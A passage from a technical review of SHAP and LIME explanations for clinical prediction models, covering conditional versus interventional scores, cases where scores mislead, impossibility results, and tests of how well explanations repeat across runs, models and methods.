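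Sundararajan and Najmi also show that conditional scores are fragile when the software estimates them directly from patient records. Suppose that each of a patient's laboratory values is unique in the dataset. Fixing any one of them leaves only that patient to average over, so the first input in every order gets all the credit and every input gets the same score, no matter what the model does. Counting patients with similar values as matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose that threshold.

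Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline, and prove that it is the only method that satisfies a longer list of axioms. The user must choose the baseline, but they see this as useful. For a refused loan applicant, the baseline could have the applicant's own age, so that age scores zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. A clinician could compare a patient with a reference patient of the same age and sex. Sundararajan and Najmi also correct Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof. They show that adding the inputs in one fixed order, without averaging over orders, also satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Uniqueness needs a further axiom, symmetry, which requires equal scores for inputs that contribute equally.

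Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version of SHAP is better in general. Interventional SHAP is "true to the model" and suits a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused them. To test this, they trained a logistic regression on loan data, ranked each applicant's inputs with each version, and set the top-ranked inputs to their averages one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result is weaker support than it looks because, in a linear model, an input's interventional score is exactly the change in output from setting that input to its average. The test therefore favors interventional SHAP by construction.

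The word "interventional" can also mislead. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) explains that the interventions are on the prediction algorithm and don't account for real-world causal relations among the features. A creatinine score of 0.25 doesn't mean that lowering the patient's creatinine, for example by dialysis, would lower their risk of the outcome.

### What does a measurement reveal?

Conditional SHAP is meant for inputs that depend on one another, as real inputs usually do. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) extended KernelSHAP to draw values for absent inputs that are consistent with the known ones. One of its methods assumes that the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution, and another gives more weight to training cases that resemble the person whose prediction is being explained. In a simulation with ten correlated,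 skewed inputs and a boosted-tree model, the average error of the scores was 1.182 for ordinary KernelSHAP and 0.199 for a combination of these two methods.

However, those errors are measured against the true conditional Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations, using linear models, and found interventional SHAP more accurate. They defined the true score as the coefficient times the input's difference from its average, which is the interventional answer. Each group measured accuracy against the definition it preferred, so the simulations show how well software computes a chosen quantity but not which quantity to choose.

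In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a random forest to predict from people's use of ten other drugs whether they had taken LSD. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten inputs and computed how much accuracy each input added on average. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional scores. They also show that, as a model approaches the true probabilities, the conditional v(S) approaches the probability of the outcome given the known inputs. Conditional scores for a good model therefore describe the information in the measurements more than how that particular model works.

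Conditional SHAP can credit features that the model doesn't use but that are correlated with ones it does, and a researcher may want this. Chen and colleagues call it being "true to the data" and tested it with gene-expression measurements from patients with leukaemia. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores, because conditional SHAP also credits the dropped genes. Another regression, the elastic net, spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. With it, interventional SHAP did about as well, and fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. A researcher looking for biomarkers may therefore do better to change the model than the SHAP version.

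The case for the conditional version is stronger in audits for discrimination. Frye's team trained a neural network on census data to predict high income, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, presumably because other inputs served as proxies for sex. Its interventional score for sex was zero, while its conditional scores were similar to the original network's. The zero is accurate about whether the network uses the sex field itself, but it would wrongly reassure an auditor who wants to know whether predictions still track sex.

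A non-zero conditional score doesn't prove that the model uses a proxy. Chen's group trained a linear model of five-year mortality on US survey data from 25,535 people and left out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave the index a score and reduced the scores of the other inputs to compensate. The index is correlated with waist circumference, which the model did use, but the score alone can't show whether that correlation matters for fairness.

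Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe the choice between conditional and interventional SHAP as a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Exact conditional scores need a separate distribution for every subset of the inputs. In practice, the analyst has to build a second set of models, whose errors also affect the explanation. The scores also depend on which inputs the analyst lists. In the lactate model of the previous section, suppose that both findings are rare and independent, and that the record holds a second copy of the blood-pressure finding. Conditional SHAP then raises lactate's score from 0.40 to about 0.43 and lowers blood pressure's from 0.10 to about 0.07, split between the two copies, even though the predictions haven't changed. Interventional SHAP would leave both scores unchanged and give the unused copy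 zero, but it has a different drawback.

### Patients who cannot exist

In the creatinine example, interventional SHAP computes v(S) for known creatinine by pairing the patient's high creatinine with urea values from all background patients. Half of the resulting patients have high creatinine and normal urea, a combination that never occurs in this hospital. The original model ignores urea, so this does no harm. Now suppose that training had produced a slightly different model:

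risk = 0.10 + 0.50·(high creatinine) + 0.30·(high creatinine with normal urea).

The last term is zero for every real patient, so both models make identical predictions for all of them, including the training patients, and have the same AUROC. But with creatinine known, the interventional v(S) is now 0.75, the average of 0.60 and 0.90. Creatinine's score rises to 0.325 and urea's falls to −0.075. High urea appears to protect the patient only because of how the model behaves for patients who don't exist. The conditional scores are still 0.125 each.

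Strictly speaking, the −0.075 is faithful, since the model's output does depend on urea for some conceivable inputs, but it has no bearing on any prediction a clinician will see. Frye and colleagues note more generally that many different formulas can agree on all real data, and that interventional SHAP can explain each of them differently.

Many measurements in clinical records constrain one another. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, name two pairs that overlap heavily: creatinine with estimated glomerular filtration rate, and systolic with mean arterial pressure. They warn that SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily within such pairs. Interventional SHAP may also combine one patient's systolic pressure of 85 mmHg with another's mean pressure of 95, although mean pressure can't exceed systolic pressure. Kumar's group describe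 the same problem for any input that an analyst computes from others, such as a product of two measurements. Overwriting one value in the calculation and keeping the rest gives the model a contradictory record.

The harm is greatest when a model's task is to spot unusual combinations. Frye's team simulated records of 20 readings that normally agree, apart from noise, and made the first five disagree with the rest in 1% of records. Their detector found these outliers with 100% accuracy. An explanation counted as correct if the five deviant readings got the five highest scores. Interventional SHAP failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP failed far less often. Interventional SHAP had created new outliers by mixing values from different records, and its scores partly reflected the detector's response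 to those. The same error might affect explanations of a hospital model that flags mislabelled blood samples by their implausible results.

A dishonest developer can also exploit the problem. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the artificial cases KernelSHAP generates, making their explanations look fair. The same attack works on LIME.

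### Correlated inputs in a heart-attack model

The UK Biobank study by Salih and colleagues shows these problems in a biomedical analysis. Most of its ten inputs were correlated, including body mass index and high cholesterol. The SHAP rank of body mass index ranged from third to last across the models, and the ranks of alcohol consumption and waist-to-hip ratio also varied. LIME explanations differed even in direction. For one participant, alcohol consumption counted towards a past heart attack in the logistic regression and the support vector machine, but against one in the decision tree and the boosted trees.

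Salih and colleagues attribute the variation to both the choice of model and the correlation among inputs. They can't separate the two effects because they neither varied the correlation while keeping the model fixed nor compared SHAP versions. Some of the variation should also appear in faithful scores, since equally accurate models can rely on different inputs from the same correlated group.

Readers tend to take a LIME coefficient as the effect of changing one input while the others stay the same, an assumption Salih's team consider unrealistic for inputs that change together.

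They recommend measuring how far correlation disturbs a ranking by removing the top input, retraining the model, and repeating, while recording how much the order of the remaining inputs shifts. In a second example, with survey data from 500 airline passengers, this measure (lower is more stable) ranged from 0.231 for boosted trees to 0.445 for a decision tree. An unstable ranking is a reason not to make much of the exact order, though a stable ranking can still be unfaithful.

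### What to report

A paper that reports SHAP scores should say which version it used, because the algorithm's name isn't enough to identify it. KernelSHAP normally computes interventional scores, although its definition is conditional. TreeSHAP can use either an interventional calculation or the walk through the trees described in the previous section. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases use the interventional calculation by default. Two papers that used "TreeSHAP with default settings" may therefore have computed different quantities, so authors should give the software release and the setting.

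The tree walk is also a poor substitute for true conditional SHAP. In the creatinine example, the trees contain no split on urea, so the walk gives creatinine 0.25 and urea 0, the same as the interventional version. In the ten-input simulation by Aas and colleagues, the walk's error was 1.181, almost identical to KernelSHAP's. Anyone who wants conditional scores needs software that estimates how the inputs depend on one another, such as the shapr package, and should report the estimation method. For tables of clinical data, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using interventional TreeSHAP by default and discussing conditional scores where the correlation is structural, such as when one column is a function of another. This advice is sensible when the aim is to measure reliance.

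Authors also need to report who the patients in the background sample were, how many there were and how they were selected. In the creatinine example, half of the background patients had high creatinine, and the patient's score was 0.25. With the same model and patient, but a background from a kidney ward where 90% had high creatinine, the average risk would be 0.55 and the score only 0.05. With a background of outpatients, 10% of whom had high creatinine, the score would be 0.45.

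Finally, authors should list the strongly correlated inputs and say how they handled them. Aas's group suggest grouping such inputs and adding up their scores. In the creatinine example, this removes the disagreement because the pair scores 0.25 in both versions. Grouping doesn't always remove the disagreement. In a mortgage default model they examined, one group of inputs raised a customer's predicted risk the most according to conditional SHAP, but lowered it the most according to KernelSHAP.

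Another option is to drop redundant inputs before training. In the materials-science study *Accurate predictive model of band gap with selected important features*, Lee and Miyamoto (2025) removed seven of 18 inputs this way, leaving no pair with a correlation much above 0.8. They report using KernelSHAP with the training set as background and up to 100 coalitions per case. Scores computed after inputs are dropped explain the smaller model, so they can't explain the original if that is the model the hospital runs.

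## What a zero or non-zero score proves about the model

A large SHAP or LIME score doesn't prove that the model used an input, and a zero doesn't prove that it didn't, although readers of the plots tend to assume both. This is true even when the scores contain no sampling error and the analyst has reported the version and the background data.

### An irrelevant input with the largest score

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares exact Shapley values with a logical definition of which inputs a prediction depends on. A set of inputs is sufficient if holding them at the patient's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one of its inputs breaks the guarantee. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

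*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) presents a decision tree with four yes/no inputs. With clinical labels added, the tree flags a blood sample for repeat testing (output 1) when exactly one of three tests is positive and nobody has yet ordered a repeat. Otherwise it outputs 0, as it does for a sample with three negative tests and no repeat order. For that sample, the three negative tests guarantee an output of 0 with or without a repeat order. No set of the sample's input values that leaves out a test guarantees this output, because that test could turn positive and trigger the flag. The three tests are therefore relevant and the repeat order is irrelevant.

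Marques-Silva and Huang compute the SHAP scores by treating all 16 combinations of inputs as equally likely. This makes the inputs independent, so interventional and conditional SHAP give the same scores. The table shows how the average output changes when the repeat order is known to be absent.

| Negative tests already known | Average output, order unknown | Average output, no order | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
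| None | 0.1875 | 0.375 | +0.1875 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random sequence of the four inputs, the repeat order is equally likely to come after none, one, two or three of the tests. Its score is therefore the mean of the last column, 0.172. Each test scores −0.120. The repeat order has the largest score even though it is irrelevant. Better sampling would not change this, because these are the exact values that sampling approximates.

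The repeat order matters only for samples with exactly one positive test, and although this sample isn't one of them, SHAP's averages include them. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) traces the failures to this averaging, because outputs for cases that have no bearing on a prediction can still change that prediction's scores.

Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no inputs. An irrelevant input ranked first for at least one prediction in 1.9% of the functions, and outranked some relevant input in 61.7%. Across all the functions, an irrelevant input ranked first in only 1,664 of about 1.05 million predictions (0.16%). Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of inputs from four up. Neither result shows how often a trained clinical model behaves this way, since training doesn't pick functions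 at random.

### A zero score for an input that changes the output

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, produce both failures in a tree with only two inputs. If we call the inputs fever and cough and treat the output as a log-odds, the tree gives 1 for any patient with a fever, 1.5 for a patient with only a cough, and −0.5 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, removing the cough leaves the output at 1, while removing the fever raises it to 1.5.

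If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. It becomes 1 when only the fever is known, 1.25 when only the cough is known, and 1 when both are known. Fever adds 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, so it scores 0. Cough adds 0.50 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it scores 0.25. The plot would suggest that cough affects the output and fever doesn't, which is the opposite of what happens when someone changes this patient's symptoms one at a time.

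The 2025 paper generalises the example by setting the outputs without fever to 1 + 2α with a cough and 1 − 6α without one. Fever still scores 0 and cough scores α. A developer could therefore give cough a score of any size without changing the output for any patient with fever. This pattern of scores does not depend on the jumps in a decision tree, since *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a continuous model with two real-valued inputs that has the same pattern.

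### How far the verdict depends on definitions

One reply is that SHAP isn't meant to find sufficient sets. Learning that there is no repeat order doubles the average output, from 0.1875 to 0.375, and the score correctly summarises such changes. This seems a fair defence of the repeat order's score, as long as nobody reads the score as a reason for this particular output. The defence is weaker for fever, which scores zero even though removing it changes the output. That failure doesn't depend on the logical definition of relevance.

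For a model that outputs a number, whether an input is relevant also depends on how large a change in the output counts. Létoffé and colleagues state a tolerance of 0.5 for the fever tree. Removing the fever changes the output by exactly 0.5, which would not count at that tolerance, so the cough would be sufficient on its own and therefore relevant. Their verdict on cough holds only with a smaller tolerance. For a ward score from 0 to 100, choosing a tolerance of five points instead of half a point could likewise change which inputs are relevant.

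The scores also depend on the assumed distribution of the inputs. If only one blood sample in ten has a repeat order, and the tests are as before, the repeat order scores 0.034 and each test scores −0.124. This ranking is sensible, although the irrelevant repeat order still doesn't score zero. Fever's score changes from zero to 0.125 if a quarter of patients have a cough instead of half. With that distribution, fever would score zero again if the tree's output for patients with neither symptom were 1/6 instead of −0.5. Changing the background distribution therefore only changes which models have the problem. Exact zeros are probably rare in hospital data, and the practical worry is a score close to zero for an input that matters.

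Some researchers defend SHAP by pointing to its record. The 2026 paper quotes one such defence, which cites discoveries in science, engineering and business and more than 34,000 citations. The paper replies that popularity can't establish rigour, which is right about the citations. A discovery that other experiments confirm does count for something, but the confirmation supports that particular finding and doesn't show that another SHAP plot is correct.

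### Corrected SHAP scores and what they cost

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the average output with a value v(S) that is 1 if the inputs in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 if they aren't. In the blood-sample example, a coalition has the value 1 only if it contains all three tests, so each test scores 1/3 and the repeat order scores 0. In the fever example, with a tolerance below 0.5, fever scores 1 and cough scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a corrected score is zero exactly when the input is irrelevant, which rules out all the failures above.

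The correction discards information that clinicians usually want. Corrected scores are never negative, so they can't show whether an input raised or lowered the risk. They also add up to 1, not to the difference between the patient's risk and the average. A set of inputs counts as sufficient only if the prediction stays the same for every possible value of the other inputs, including combinations that no patient could have.

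The corrected scores are also harder to compute. For one class of Boolean circuits, ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that the corrected scores are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for them is known. Huang and Marques-Silva had already argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that any Shapley-type score that respects relevance would probably be similarly hard to compute.

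The group's software, nuSHAP, reduces computation by checking sufficiency against a finite sample of cases. It treats a set of features as sufficient if no case in the sample contradicts it, so missing a rare counterexample can change the scores. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the results are accurate for the data but may not fully reflect the model. On most benchmark datasets, nuSHAP ran in under five seconds per prediction.

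Its rankings often differ from SHAP's. On an overlap measure from 0 to 1 that emphasises the top few inputs, mean agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree on the four-input iris dataset, about 0.4 for a nearest-neighbour model of spam with 57 inputs, and 0 for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. The group concludes that the two methods' results are essentially uncorrelated, which is an overstatement for the small datasets. Disagreement between the two definitions also can't show which one a clinician should prefer.

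sSHAP is a fix that needs less computation. It replaces the model's output with 1 if the model predicts the same class as it does for the patient, and 0 otherwise, then averages as usual. On six small trees with several output classes, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 4 to 15 of each tree's 16 or 24 possible cases, while sSHAP never did. But sSHAP can't help when the model already outputs only 0 or 1. In the blood-sample example, it only reverses the sign of every score, and the repeat order still ranks first.

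### Why a score cannot reveal the effect of a small change

A clinician may want to know whether a slightly higher lactate would raise the predicted risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP scores alone can't answer such questions for flexible models.

Suppose two models have lactate as their only input. The patient's value is 2.0, and the background consists of two patients with values of 1.0 and 4.0. Each model's output follows straight lines between the following points.

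| Lactate | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 2.0 (the patient) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4.0 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

Both models predict a risk of 0.30 for the patient and an average risk of 0.20 for the background data, so lactate gets a score of +0.10 in each. But a higher lactate level raises the predicted risk in model A and lowers it in model B. The positive score shows only that the patient's predicted risk is above the background average.

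The theorem applies to any method that is complete and linear. Complete means the scores add up to the prediction minus the background average. This property is called local accuracy in SHAP. Linear means an input's score depends only on its own function when the model is a sum of functions, one for each input. Interventional SHAP has both properties. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense when inputs are correlated, because it can give a non-zero score to an input that the model does not use.

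Two further conditions must hold. Some of the background data must lie outside the range around the patient's values that the question covers, and the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

Now let a reader use the score to decide between two descriptions of the model near the patient, such as "risk rises with lactate" and "risk falls with lactate". Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

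sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where each term is the reader's worst success rate over all the models that fit one of the descriptions. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each. The proof works as in the table: for any two local behaviours, it constructs models that behave in those ways near the patient and still receive the same score.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean SHAP is wrong half the time. Bilodeau's group also study averages. For models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they show that under mild conditions the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the local effect 25% to 50% of the time. In their experiments with neural networks, SHAP was close to random guessing at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and which inputs the output was sensitive to. LIME and gradients could do better on simple tabular data,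 but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

The theorem as stated doesn't cover boosted trees, because their output changes in steps rather than along sloping lines. But the scores would be just as uninformative if the two lactate curves were step functions with the same values at 1.0, 2.0 and 4.0.

The theorem still allows several ways to learn how a feature affects the model's output. SHAP identifies the effects in a linear model. For very small changes in a smooth model, the gradient (the slope of the output at the patient's values) gives the effect directly. Stronger assumptions about the model can also make the scores informative. Anyone who can run the model can also change the lactate value and look at the output.

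### When LIME drops an input

LIME isn't complete, so this theorem doesn't apply to it, but its coefficients can vanish for a different reason. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg derive what tabular LIME returns, given many samples, when the model is linear. Their formula for an input's coefficient amounts to

model's slope × (average value inside the patient's bin − average value outside it),

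where both averages use LIME's closeness weights. The coefficient is therefore zero for an input that the model ignores, but also for one that it uses if the two averages are equal.

Suppose risk rises steadily with heart rate and the patient's heart rate falls in one of the two middle bins. The samples outside the bin include both lower and higher heart rates, and at a certain kernel width these can balance so that heart rate gets a score of zero. Under the formula, this can happen whenever the patient's value is further from the population average than the middle of its bin is. It can't happen in the lowest and highest bins, because all the other samples lie on one side.

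Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrate the effect with the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ and eight unused inputs. x₁ and x₂ have equally strong effects, but at a kernel width of 1 their LIME coefficients are about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, x₂ gets a coefficient of zero while x₁ stays in the explanation. Running LIME again with more samples would not correct this. Their analysis measures closeness by the actual distance between values, while the standard software counts matching bins, so x₂ won't necessarily disappear at 0.53 in that software. They also show that LIME's fitted line generally doesn't match the model's prediction for the patient, even for a linear model like this one.

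A coefficient can also be zero because the replacement value is the same as the original. LIME explains an image by blanking out regions of it. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) gives the example of a linear model with large weights on a region that is already black. Replacing black pixels with black ones changes nothing, so the region gets a coefficient of zero.

### Inferences that remain valid

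A non-zero interventional SHAP score, computed exactly, proves that the model's output depends on the input for at least some combinations of values, since an input that the model ignores scores zero. The dependence may appear only when the software mixes the patient's values with those of background patients, as with the repeat order, so the score doesn't prove that changing the input would alter this patient's prediction. A KernelSHAP or LIME score proves dependence only if it is larger than sampling noise could produce. A non-zero conditional SHAP score doesn't prove that the model uses the input, as the urea example in the previous section showed.

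If the model has no interactions, the scores show the direction of an input's effect. Each input's interventional score is then its contribution minus its average contribution over the background, so plotting the scores against the input's values for many patients shows the shape of the effect. With interactions, one patient's score can't show direction, but scores from a cohort can still reveal an input that a single explanation missed. In the fever example, the patient with both symptoms has a fever score of 0, but the mean absolute score over the four possible patients is 0.25.

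A zero score for one patient proves very little by itself. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, to find out whether a normal lactate would change a patient's predicted risk, the analyst substitutes a normal value and compares the outputs. If they differ, the model depends on lactate for this patient, regardless of the score.

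If changing an input leaves the output the same, the input may still matter in combination with another. Huang and Marques-Silva give a function that works like a monitor showing the reading of whichever of two sensors a switch selects. When both sensors read "abnormal", flipping the switch alone doesn't change the output, and the switch's exact SHAP score is also zero. But the switch is still relevant, because flipping it and changing the unselected sensor's reading together change the output. Finding such cases requires changing inputs in pairs or larger groups. For eCARTv5, which has 97 inputs, trying 20 values of each input takes 1,940 model runs per patient, and trying a single replacement for every pair takes 4,656.

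## Testing whether an explanation repeats

The errors described in the previous section affect even exact scores. Scores also vary with the random samples used by KernelSHAP and LIME, the background patients chosen for SHAP, and the model itself, which is only one of many that the same data could have produced. To measure the effect of each, an analyst can change one, recompute the scores and compare the results.

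Most of these tests take little computing time. Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, timed SHAP on 50 patients. TreeSHAP took under 0.4 seconds for each of three tree models, while KernelSHAP took 6 seconds for a logistic regression and 102 seconds for a support vector machine. A ranking that changes from run to run can't support a claim about which measurement matters most. But a repeatable ranking isn't necessarily correct, because software that printed the same list for every patient and every model would pass every test in this section.

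### Measuring agreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) proposed six measures of agreement between explanations. They first interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance, of whom 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction and 24 said that raw scores from different methods aren't directly comparable. The measures therefore compare which inputs rank highest, their order and the signs of their scores. Clinical researchers have since adopted several of these measures.

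Suppose SHAP and LIME explain one ward patient's predicted risk as follows.

| Input | SHAP score | LIME score |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +0.12 | +0.09 |
| Respiratory rate | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Blood pressure | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Age | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Heart rate | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Temperature | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The top three features by absolute attribution are lactate, respiratory rate and blood pressure for SHAP, and respiratory rate, lactate and age for LIME.

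| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap (feature agreement) | Inputs on both top-k lists, divided by k | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Jaccard overlap | Inputs on both lists, divided by inputs on either | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Rank agreement | Inputs in the same position on both lists, divided by k | 0/3 = 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the inputs on both lists whose scores have the same sign | 2/2 = 1 |
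| Spearman rank correlation | 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an input's two ranks and n the number of inputs | 0.89 |

The same pair of explanations scores anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on the measure, so an "agreement" score means little unless the paper says which measure it used. The two explanations also disagree on whether age raises or lowers the risk, but their sign agreement is still 1 because age is on only one of the two lists.

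Chance produces some overlap too. Two random lists of k inputs out of n share k²/n inputs on average. With 12 inputs, two random top-five lists share about two, so an overlap of three out of five is weak evidence of agreement, though it would be strong evidence with eCARTv5's 97 inputs. Similarly, a rank correlation below about 0.58 doesn't differ significantly from zero when there are 12 inputs. When a model has many inputs, rank correlation also depends mostly on the order of those with scores near zero, which few readers care about, so it is best reported together with a top-k overlap.

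### Changing one thing at a time

| Change | Keep fixed | What a large change in the scores points to |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed of the explanation software | Model, patient, background data, settings | Sampling noise, from too few coalitions or altered patients |
| Background sample, redrawn from the same population | Model, patient, seed | A background sample that is too small |
| Background population | Model, patient, seed | A comparison with a different reference group |
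| Training seed or training sample | Model type, explanation method | Near-equal models that rely on different inputs, often because the inputs are redundant |
| Model type | Training data, explanation method | A ranking that describes one model and not the disease |
| SHAP to LIME | Model, patient | Different definitions of the score, or a poor fit by one method |

The seed test comes first because it shows how much noise the other comparisons contain. If SHAP's rankings from two different seeds correlate at only 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 with LIME's ranking is weak evidence of a difference between the methods. Researchers often fix the seed so that others can reproduce their plots, as Alalawi did for SHAP and LIME. A fixed seed also reproduces the noise, so the analyst has to change the seed to run this test. TreeSHAP passes automatically because it doesn't sample.

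In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026) repeated SHAP and LIME five times for 3,670 patients. Their model uses 79 inputs to predict arm lymphoedema (swelling) after radiotherapy for breast cancer. Each SHAP run used 300 coalitions and a new background of 30 patients, and each LIME run used 1,000 altered patients.

| Average over pairs of runs | SHAP | LIME |
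|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, all 79 inputs | 0.592 | 0.619 |
| Jaccard overlap, top ten | 0.433 | 0.671 |

These Jaccard values correspond to about six shared inputs out of ten for SHAP and eight for LIME. A clinician comparing SHAP plots from two runs would therefore see about four of the top ten inputs change. Umbrico and colleagues attribute SHAP's variation to the background data, but they changed the seed at the same time and used only 300 coalitions to estimate 79 scores, fewer than four per score. Sampling noise may therefore explain much of the variation. Running SHAP again with the same 30 patients and several thousand coalitions would separate the two causes.

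LIME's lists of top inputs were more repeatable partly because they hardly differed between patients. The same four inputs were among the top five for more than 99% of patients, and two of the four only recorded that a piece of information was unknown. LIME's straight-line model also fitted poorly, explaining 56% of the variation in the clinical model's output near each patient.

LIME's ranking was also less faithful than SHAP's to what the model relied on, even though its top ten inputs were more repeatable. When the team replaced each patient's top-ranked inputs with other patients' values, a form of masking, the model's score for its predicted class fell by an average of 0.378 with SHAP's ranking, 0.225 with LIME's and 0.039 with a random order. The team had averaged each method's scores over the five runs before this test, which removed some of the noise, so a single SHAP run would probably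 have done worse. Averaging several runs is a reasonable remedy for scores that fail the seed test.

### Retraining and changing the model

Alalawi trained five types of model on the blood results of 615 people, most of them healthy donors, to identify the stage of hepatitis C. All five exceeded 94% accuracy on the test patients. SHAP's rankings of the 12 inputs correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 among the three tree-based models, but at 0.52 to 0.64 between those models and the logistic regression or support vector machine. With 12 inputs, the support vector machine's correlations with the tree models, 0.52 to 0.57, are too low to distinguish from chance. Yet SHAP ranked the liver enzyme AST first for all five models.

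Agreement among the three tree models seems to be weaker evidence that the leading markers carry robust information than Alalawi suggests, because the models are similar and may favor the same inputs when several are redundant. AST's first place in all five models is better evidence, though it concerns the information in the data more than any one model's reliance on AST. The gap between the tree models and the other two is also hard to interpret, because Alalawi used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP with 30 background points for the others. Running KernelSHAP on the tree models as well would have shown how much of the gap came from the software.

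### Deterioration and readmission in two Australian hospitals

*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) combined several of these tests on two sets of hospital records. One task was to predict whether an adult ward patient would trigger a red-flag deterioration alert within eight hours, using vital signs, values derived from them, demographics and length of stay. The other was to predict whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days, using administrative, medication and pathology data.

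For each task, they trained a lasso logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network, and ran each algorithm five times. They used the regression's coefficients as its explanation. They explained the trees with SHAP, and the network with both SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which passes the network's output back through its layers and divides it among the inputs. They did not test LIME. The patient-level results below cover only patients whose outcome the models predicted correctly.

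| Agreement for individual patients | Deterioration | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| All methods name the same top contributor | 84% | 55% |
| All methods name the same top two, in any order | 20% | under 1% |
| All methods name the same top three | under 3% | not given |
| Sign agreement between SHAP on trees and on the network: top contributor | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Sign agreement: top five | 0.86 | 0.75 |
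| Sign agreement: all inputs | 0.58 | 0.41 |

The first three rows use a strict standard. A patient counts as a disagreement even if the two methods share one of their top two inputs, so the 20% doesn't mean that the lists had little in common. Still, many clinical displays show three or more reasons for a prediction, and a clinician who switched methods would almost never see the same three. The methods reliably agreed on the sign of the leading input, but across the whole set their signs matched only about half the time, as expected by chance.

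Redundancy among the vital signs probably explains part of the disagreement. Brankovic and colleagues left out rank agreement on the advice of their clinical collaborator, because the order of such closely related inputs isn't informative. Even when they counted a vital sign and its derived values as one input, agreement on the top contributor for deterioration was only 82%, so the disagreement wasn't just between related values such as oxygen saturation and its minimum.

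The design can't show whether the model or the explanation method caused most of the disagreement, because both change between SHAP on trees and Deep Taylor Decomposition on a network. Some results do separate them. SHAP's cohort-level rankings changed little when the team retrained the same type of model, while those from Deep Taylor Decomposition were the least consistent. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, a companion paper by Brankovic, Huang and colleagues on the same two tasks, used a different network design. In that paper, Deep Taylor Decomposition ranked level of consciousness first for deterioration. With the later network, in the first of the five runs, it ranked the number of recorded vital signs first and left consciousness out of the top five.

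The team also compared its explanations of the deterioration predictions with the alerts that followed. The hospital's system had recorded which measurement triggered each alert, such as blood pressure or respiratory rate. An explanation counted as a match if its top input was that measurement or a value derived from it. SHAP matched 48% of the time on the boosted trees and 69% on the network, and Deep Taylor Decomposition matched 73%. In many of the misses, the top input was length of stay or another administrative input that can't trigger an alert. Excluding those cases, which made up 37% of the total for the trees, all three match rates were between 75% and 80%.

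This comparison tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it reflects what the model relied on. The trigger is a fact about the patient up to eight hours later, and the model may have predicted it from something else. If the trees relied mainly on length of stay, an explanation that ranked length of stay first was faithful, but the comparison counted it as a miss. Removing those cases then raised the match rate by discarding explanations that may have been correct. A program that ignored the model and picked each patient's most abnormal vital sign might also score well.

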